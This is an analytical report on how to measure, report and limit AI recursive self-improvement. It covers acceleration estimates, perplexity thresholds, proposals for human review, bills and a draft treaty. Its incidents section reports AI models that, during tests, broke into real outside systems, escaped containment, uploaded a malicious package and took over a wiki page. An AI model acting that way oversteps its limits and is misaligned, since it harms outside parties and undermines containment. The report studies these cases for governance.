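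To stay below the threshold, a company could also have a person approve every step of an AI-led project without reading much of it, and then call the project a collaboration. The standard would therefore need to define what the human has to contribute.

### The speed of capability gains

None of these measures shows whether AI is improving faster, which is the main fear about RSI. To measure that, evaluators look at the models the research produces. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model, and a steeper rise over time means faster progress. Epoch AI also compares the index with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. A standard for RSI needs that distinction because a company that buys twice as many chips may progress faster without any self-improvement.

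METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure how much faster the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

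Anthropic already has a threshold based on this kind of measure. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's own work and not extra compute. In August the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its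 early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

METR's interval shows why such disputes are hard to settle. If a developer has to act once its best estimate reaches 2, Anthropic, at 1.9, would not quite have had to. It would have had to act under a rule that requires action unless the developer can show that the true figure is below 2, since the interval extends to 2.8. Putting the burden of proof on developers would cause more false alarms, but it would also give them an incentive they currently lack to pay for better measurement.

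The standard would also have to define "twice as fast". By Cotra's calculation, Anthropic could describe the same acceleration as a speed-up of two, three or ten, depending on whether it measured overall capability growth, algorithmic progress or research labour. Cotra treats capability growth as the combined result of more training compute and better algorithms. If each previously supplied half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. Tripling that rate with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. She arrives at roughly ten after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find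 and for uncertainty in her other inputs.

Anthropic's staff estimated the boost to their own work at about twelve times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But this agreement is weak evidence, because METR's earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

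Benchmark indexes rank models fairly well, but a gain of ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. If it doesn't, saying that progress is "twice as fast" has no exact meaning. Epoch AI has also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, so it may not extend to everything that AI does. This matters less for recursive self-improvement, because programming and mathematics are much of what AI research consists of. The more pressing problem is that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

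### Perplexity

Perplexity is attractive in large part because it should stay useful for longer as a measure. Developers build a language model in two main stages, and perplexity measures only the result of the first. In that stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, developers reward good answers and successful work.

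To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model has not trained on and records the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If the text has n tokens and those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which researchers also call "pretraining loss". Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The log-perplexity is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.83, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

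In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the scores of OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) count thirteen models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability these models gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability is about one half.

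Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

RSI could explain this acceleration, but so could ordinary human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Perplexity measures how good the model is, so it cannot show whether humans or AI improved it. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the test itself accounts for part of the measured acceleration, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

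Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models assign a sentence the same probability, for a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 15 tokens and the other into 12, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Standard-setters could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI's private code would be an awkward choice for its competitors.

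### Limits on how far AI may go

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they adopted Pachocki's suggestion to use perplexity as the measure. The proposal restores the agreed stopping points that OpenAI had left out of its September plan.

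Suppose the laboratories set a perplexity-based limit of 0.70. A company with a model at 0.76 could keep improving its pretraining until the model reached 0.70. It would then have to wait until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached an agreed milestone. This kind of limit is attractive because developers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model acquires many of its most dangerous skills.

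It is hard to decide where the limit should go. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but perplexity does not indicate where human ability lies. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The laboratories could see afterward that breakthroughs in mathematics began at a score of 0.76, but they would have to guess what happens at 0.70.

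Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he thinks that as the basis for a limit it misses too much, is too easy to game and gives laboratories a bad incentive.

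There is strong evidence that pretraining loss misses too much. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also score similarly on loss, so the almost three years between them look like a period of little progress on OpenAI's graph. Loss and capability can also diverge in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why loss broke from its trend in 2026 while capability indexes did not.

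Companies might realistically try to game a perplexity limit. They normally want high benchmark scores, and evaluators know how to look for models that have seen the answers. Under a limit, a company would instead want its model to look worse than it is. It could, for example, leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would raise the model's perplexity but leave most of its abilities intact.

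A laboratory that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds that it could spend the pause finding better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit moved. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

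These objections are convincing if perplexity is the only measure, but weaker against what Pachocki proposed, since Kaplan describes the limits as based on "loss and other measurements". Perplexity could work as an early trigger, so that any model below a certain score must go through fuller tests after reinforcement learning. But even accurate limits on capability would not show whether people still control the research. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid RSI without human oversight, so a standard has to cover how a laboratory organizes the work.

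### When does routine development become RSI?

Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, aims to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

The word "configurations" matters because two laboratories can have the same percentage but different risks. Suppose that AI leads 26 per cent of the research at both. At one, it cleans data and speeds up existing software, and people decide what goes into the next model. At the other, it designs the tests that determine whether its successor is safe. The second arrangement is much more dangerous, because a flaw in the current model could pass unnoticed into the next one.

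A standard could use the definition from Ginns and colleagues, in which RSI begins when an AI system can take a change to itself or its successor through every stage, from the first idea to testing and adoption, without human involvement. A laboratory could therefore automate most of the loop and still interrupt it by having people evaluate the changes, provided the evaluation was more than a formality.

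Under this proposal, human researchers would sort the AI's expected actions into risk tiers before each project. Routine work could then go ahead at full speed. Humans would have to approve a written case before the AI did anything harder to reverse, such as changing the training process for the next model or the evaluations it will face. Creating or promoting a successor would always require human approval.

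This is a better trigger for human review than any percentage, because it applies to the steps that matter and requires no estimate of how much research AI does. But research is unpredictable, so agents will keep proposing actions that nobody classified in advance. And if research speeds up tenfold, requests for approval may too, until reviewers approve them without scrutiny. To guard against that, the standard could require laboratories to report how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they refuse.

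### Which incidents would count?

No measure of automated research would have detected the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in was a preview of the risks of recursive self-improvement but not a direct result of it. A standard that covered only incidents caused by self-improvement would not have covered the break-in.

It would have missed Anthropic's incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted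 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

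A severity scale based only on damage would rate these cases largely by luck, because a model that breaks into an unimportant system could as easily have broken into a hospital's. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, is based on harm to people and the environment and also on how far a plant's layers of protection failed, so an event can get a serious rating even if nobody is hurt. On a similar scale for AI, the Hugging Face incident would rate highly because the agents escaped from an environment built to contain them, and Anthropic's cases would too because the barrier was missing and the models carried on regardless. Attempted concealment should raise the rating further.

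Classifying incidents by cause would be less reliable. OpenAI's planned reporting framework, for instance, is for misalignment incidents. Anthropic decided that its own cases involved misalignment, but a less candid company could have classified them as configuration errors, on the grounds that it had told the models to attack and its staff had set up the test wrongly. Developers would have less room to choose a convenient category if they had to rate what happened before explaining the cause.

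The standard would also have to specify which incidents developers must report. Lehane wants companies to promptly notify affected parties in writing if a model, during development or evaluation, gets around another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably Anthropic's break-ins.

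The rule might not cover the malicious package, because people can often upload software to a public repository without getting around any security controls, even though the package could harm anyone who downloaded it. It would also be unclear whom to notify. Fortune reported a similar case in which OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki and the company did not disclose it. If the page was open to public editing, the agents might not have broken through any controls either. A reporting threshold should therefore also cover unauthorised actions that could harm outsiders, however the model got access, and the reports should go to a public authority as well as to known victims. It should also cover near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but reaches nobody, because they reveal the same weakness before anyone gets hurt.

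Human review could stop some incidents before they need a severity rating. Lehane writes that OpenAI introduced monitoring of everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that the model must pass before wider use inside the company. A common standard could also require a test to pause whenever the model contacts a system outside an approved list, until a person has reviewed the contact.

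That rule might have stopped the Hugging Face agents early, if the monitoring worked outside the environment they escaped from. But Anthropic's cases show that it could fail when staff believe a test has no internet connection, because they then have little reason to watch for outside contact. Developers would therefore have to run the check even in tests they think are sealed. They could also train models to stop and alert a person if the models find signs that a supposed simulation is real, since Anthropic's models came across such signs and kept going.

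## Which proposals would limit or forbid self-improvement instead?

OpenAI's September plan would let governments learn how much of its research a developer had automated, but it would not require any developer to stop. In the autumn of 2026, national leaders, campaigners, members of Congress and the heads of the AI companies proposed stricter measures, ranging from compulsory testing to prison sentences of up to twenty years. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty from 2025, would halt progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

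### A declaration without a limit

The mildest text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, the day OpenAI published its plan. According to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. More joined within days.

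The declaration asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

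The text doesn't mention self-improvement or set any limit or threshold. If the new institution later set a threshold, crossing it would lead only to a meeting. On testing, though, the signatories went further than OpenAI, which had ruled out "mandatory prerelease review" in its standards. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, half of the ten countries OpenAI wanted as partners, signed at the launch and so asked for something its plan excludes.

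The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reported that the United States and China did not sign. In November another diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, also argued for cooperation, on the grounds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### Companies that would slow down together

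The company heads called for slower AI development, but not for a law. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September calling on AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. He promised that progress would "still seem fast". Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours.

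In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development across the whole frontier. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic.

According to Martin, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls. Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, even though saying so could cost the company money.

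Companies had earlier promised to halt or delay their work if their technology advanced faster than their own safeguards. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's 2025 statement that it would "halt further development", a similar statement from Meta, and Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models. That condition depends only on the company itself, whereas a single rival that keeps going can release every other company from a promise that depends on rivals.

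The new condition is more than an excuse, because a pause by one company alone may achieve little. If the companies mean it, they should want outsiders to confirm that everyone has slowed down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

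Martin explains that the companies talk of pacing rather than a pause because people in the industry tend to believe that if a technology can be invented, someone eventually will invent it. An indefinite pause therefore looks impractical to them, and they hope to slow development just enough to get safeguards in place first.

### Limits until self-improvement is safe

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and supported by more than 300 prominent people, asks for binding prohibitions but leaves governments to choose them, so a government could satisfy it without restricting self-improvement. In their press release, the campaigners say governments should agree to prohibit uses and behaviours that people everywhere consider too dangerous, and should enforce the prohibitions. They cite the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as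 precedents. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), they want the lines to build on existing international frameworks and the companies' voluntary commitments, with a deadline at the end of 2026.

By late September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with CeSIA and The Future Society during the General Assembly, explicitly asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". The companies' own limits would be the starting point for a common threshold, which outsiders would verify. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including for internal deployment. Auditors would choose the tests and publish their findings. The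 statement lists no exceptions.

Lehane's condition for OpenAI is worded almost the same way, but it covers only fully autonomous recursive self-improvement and leaves open who would decide. The civil society groups would take that decision away from the companies, which, they say, now "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

The Future of Life Institute signed that statement but also made stricter demands. On 24 September its president called on every country to act immediately (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He wanted companies to need a licence before developing or releasing a system, executives to face criminal liability if their systems caused significant harm, and governments to halt RSI development. Four days later Brakel asked countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use" of RSI until researchers had worked out how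 to make it safe.

Unlike a halt to development, a limit on use would let a company keep building better research agents as long as it restricted how it ran them. Aguirre would let companies build "controllable AI tools" for science and medicine.

Aguirre also proposes that countries close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This is useful for governments with no frontier laboratory. Spain, for example, cannot order an American company to open its research to inspectors, but it can refuse to let the company sell there. Whether that would change the company's behavior depends on how many other countries did the same.

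All these groups would lift the limit once self-improvement is safe, but none of them describes what evidence would show that it is. A company could claim to have the evidence within a year, and a sceptical regulator could reject it indefinitely.

### Bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed both temporary and permanent bans. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would make self-improving AI illegal until the federal government had put safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for offenders. The ban is one part of a wider bill to regulate the industry, Common Dreams reported in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

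Representative Greg Casar wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. The ban would last until "we have better control on the situation". When an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to a much broader bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

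That broader bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach the human level. This definition is unusually wide, since most writers reserve the word for AI well beyond human ability.

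The ban on superintelligence proposed by Casar and Sanders would be permanent. A separate pause on advanced AI would end once a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules for safe development. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

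The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of these covers self-improvement: "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, inside a company or outside it. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

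Even some allies hesitated, including Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. He praised the sponsors but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with a similar aim.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed alternative comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable before it can automate AI research. The treaty would restrict two things that AI progress needs, compute and new research, without defining self-improvement.

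The compute rules count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would prohibit the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval, and the authorities would monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.

The upper limit is low enough that a developer could not retrain DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B from scratch. By the researchers' figures, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models.

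Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 16 would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone breaking the rules with a cluster that small could carry out an unapproved medium-sized run fairly easily, but a prohibited run would take too long to be useful.

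These limits would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. A single invention can also cut compute faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. And someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute.

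The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade the treaty's checks. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI.

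The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, which could later admit other powers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. Other countries would therefore get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for joining. Those that refused would face export controls and perhaps sanctions, and the coalition could go further and disrupt a project building superintelligence. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would check compliance.

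Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might require three things before lifting the restrictions: a field of alignment research with years of successes, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Development would then resume under global monitoring. These conditions are much more specific than "until it can be done safely", though governments would still have to decide which experts must agree.

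The two governments showed no wish to sign such a treaty, so the draft also sets out a staged introduction, starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible. More demanding steps follow as political support grows. The early stages could closely resemble OpenAI's shared measurements and incident reports. But waiting for political support conflicts with Scher and colleagues' own argument that delay is dangerous because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system.

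They also warned that once developers have trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments must also control how people run the system. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a government that adopted the draft today would probably need to add rules for existing models.

### Would a standard only record the danger?

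Supporters of limits think that a standard without a stopping rule would only track the problem as it gets worse. Suppose a company reports that AI leads 30 per cent of its research, then 60, then 90. If the standard only requires reports, the company has complied at every step. Human review doesn't necessarily change this, since the reviewer works for the company and may have no duty to stop anything. Sanders and his allies can point to the companies' earlier promises to halt, which his office says the companies have taken no meaningful steps to honour.

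Those who favour standards can reply that nobody can enforce a limit without a way to measure it. AI Safety Connect asks for a common threshold, and someone has to define what it measures. Reports can also lead to limits. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in early November, and Reason notes that Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day. One post by a member of Congress is far from a law, but he would have had less evidence to cite without the estimate.

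This justifies measuring at once, but not postponing the stopping rule. If standard-setters can agree on when a person must review the research, they can also agree on when it must halt, even if they set the level cautiously and revise it. Altman and Brockman accepted this when they proposed their limits in November. The company heads' own condition for slowing down also supports a shared stopping rule, since it would bind their rivals too.

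### Can lawmakers define what they want to ban?

The American bill shows how badly a ban can go wrong. Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Its ban on precursors depends on what a system could do, regardless of how its owner uses it. A bank that used a general coding model to maintain its payment software could therefore break the law if the same model could automate AI research. The sponsors' own press release said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly rather than intentionally.

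Sanders could answer that the bill is meant to cover today's frontier models, because he thinks companies are already losing control of them. That would justify the pause on building more advanced systems, but not a ban on possessing a coding assistant. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

Scher and colleagues avoid having to define self-improvement by counting FLOP, which is far easier to define. Their compute limit would stop a large training run even if people had written all the code, so it would forbid much work that doesn't involve AI improving itself. Because progress also comes from better methods, they also need the ban on research. That brings back the problem of definition, since officials would have to decide which machine learning papers lead towards superintelligence.

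A ban could also take away tools that make AI safer. OpenAI says it needs AI systems to help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on, and that depending on them would be an "irresponsible gamble". That may be true of aligning superintelligence, but it is less persuasive for simpler tasks, such as having AI agents search millions of test records for signs of misbehaviour, which people could not read without help.

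Casar's skinny bill could avoid most of this by banning a process instead of an ability. If it used the definition from Ginns and colleagues, it would forbid only a loop that runs from idea to adoption without people, and would not affect the bank's coding model. It would also permit a laboratory in which AI did nearly everything and one employee approved the result with little scrutiny, so the bill would have to specify how much the employee must understand before approving it.

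## Which international bodies could set and keep the standard?

A country can pass a ban or a reporting rule on its own, but an international standard needs an organisation to write it, revise it as AI changes and check whether countries follow it. Six existing bodies could each do part of this work.

| Body | Members | Legal power | Technical skill | Ability to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Ten, including the United States and the EU | None | High in testing models | None of its own; some members test models by agreement with developers |
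| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | None, though members can pass laws | Little | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN countries in the Dialogue | None | High in reviewing evidence | None |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China | None, unless a law or contract cites a standard | High in general engineering, lower on frontier models | None; private auditors certify companies that ask |
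| Appia Foundation | 13 companies at launch | None, unless a contract cites its specifications | Growing, mostly on AI products | None; outside assessors check companies that agree |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 37 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | A founding treaty, but no known power over developers | Unproven | None known |

None of the six bodies can send inspectors into a laboratory without its consent. The only ones that include both the United States and China are the UN bodies, ISO and IEC, which have less expertise in frontier models than the safety institutes do.

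### The network of safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body most like the group OpenAI has in mind. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

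The Network's main product so far is a guide for outside evaluators, which members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. These details can change the result. Two institutes may reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one gives it ten minutes for a problem and the other gives it a day.

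Individual members have written about questions the guide leaves open. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, not only the model inside it. This matters for self-improvement because a research agent's abilities depend heavily on its tools and the computers it can use. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can about their methods but hold back details that would help attackers or let the test questions leak into training data. The members plan to work next on evaluating agents.

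All of this work involves testing models. To measure how much of a company's research is led by AI, an institute would need the company's internal records, which the Network has no right to see. Even its members' access to unreleased models mostly depends on companies' goodwill. OpenAI says its testing partnerships with the American and British institutes have led to concrete improvements in its systems, but a company can end such a partnership.

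The United States already has a good deal of influence here. The guide builds on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Any government agency would do the same for its own country, but the statement may make other members suspicious if CAISI proposes a threshold that suits American companies.

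The Network's membership also differs from OpenAI's list of partners. Constantin's list of ten countries includes Germany and India, which are not members in their own right, but omits the European Union, which is a member. The omission is odd because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies, while most safety institutes can only ask developers to cooperate.

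### The G7

The G7 has the political weight that the safety institutes lack. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or technical staff, so it relies on its members' governments or other organisations to carry out what the leaders agree.

G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies over lunch at their summit in Évian, France, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one earlier formal summit session with business leaders, a 2011 meeting with internet executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the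 countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Canada supported the idea of a coalition, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that nothing binding came of the lunch.

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements unanimously, according to closing remarks by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, published by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. In the statement on economic growth, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to look into frontier AI. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) lists the subjects as financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would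 give other countries access to advanced American models. Altman's forum proposal included a similar inducement two weeks later, but OpenAI left it out of its September plan.

The G7 Research Group (2026) found that the summit's digital commitments were few, but that their substance more than made up for it. That substance is hard to see for self-improving AI, because finance officials may learn a lot about jobs and banks without asking how a laboratory trains its next model.

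In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a website where companies voluntarily answer questions about how they follow the code. OpenAI's answers, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, describe "structured scorecards" for assessing risks at different stages of development. To compare two companies, a government would need to see the scores as well. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* notes that using the framework's brand does not mean a participant's practices have been endorsed, and proposes a council to review the answers and publish recommendations.

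### The United Nations

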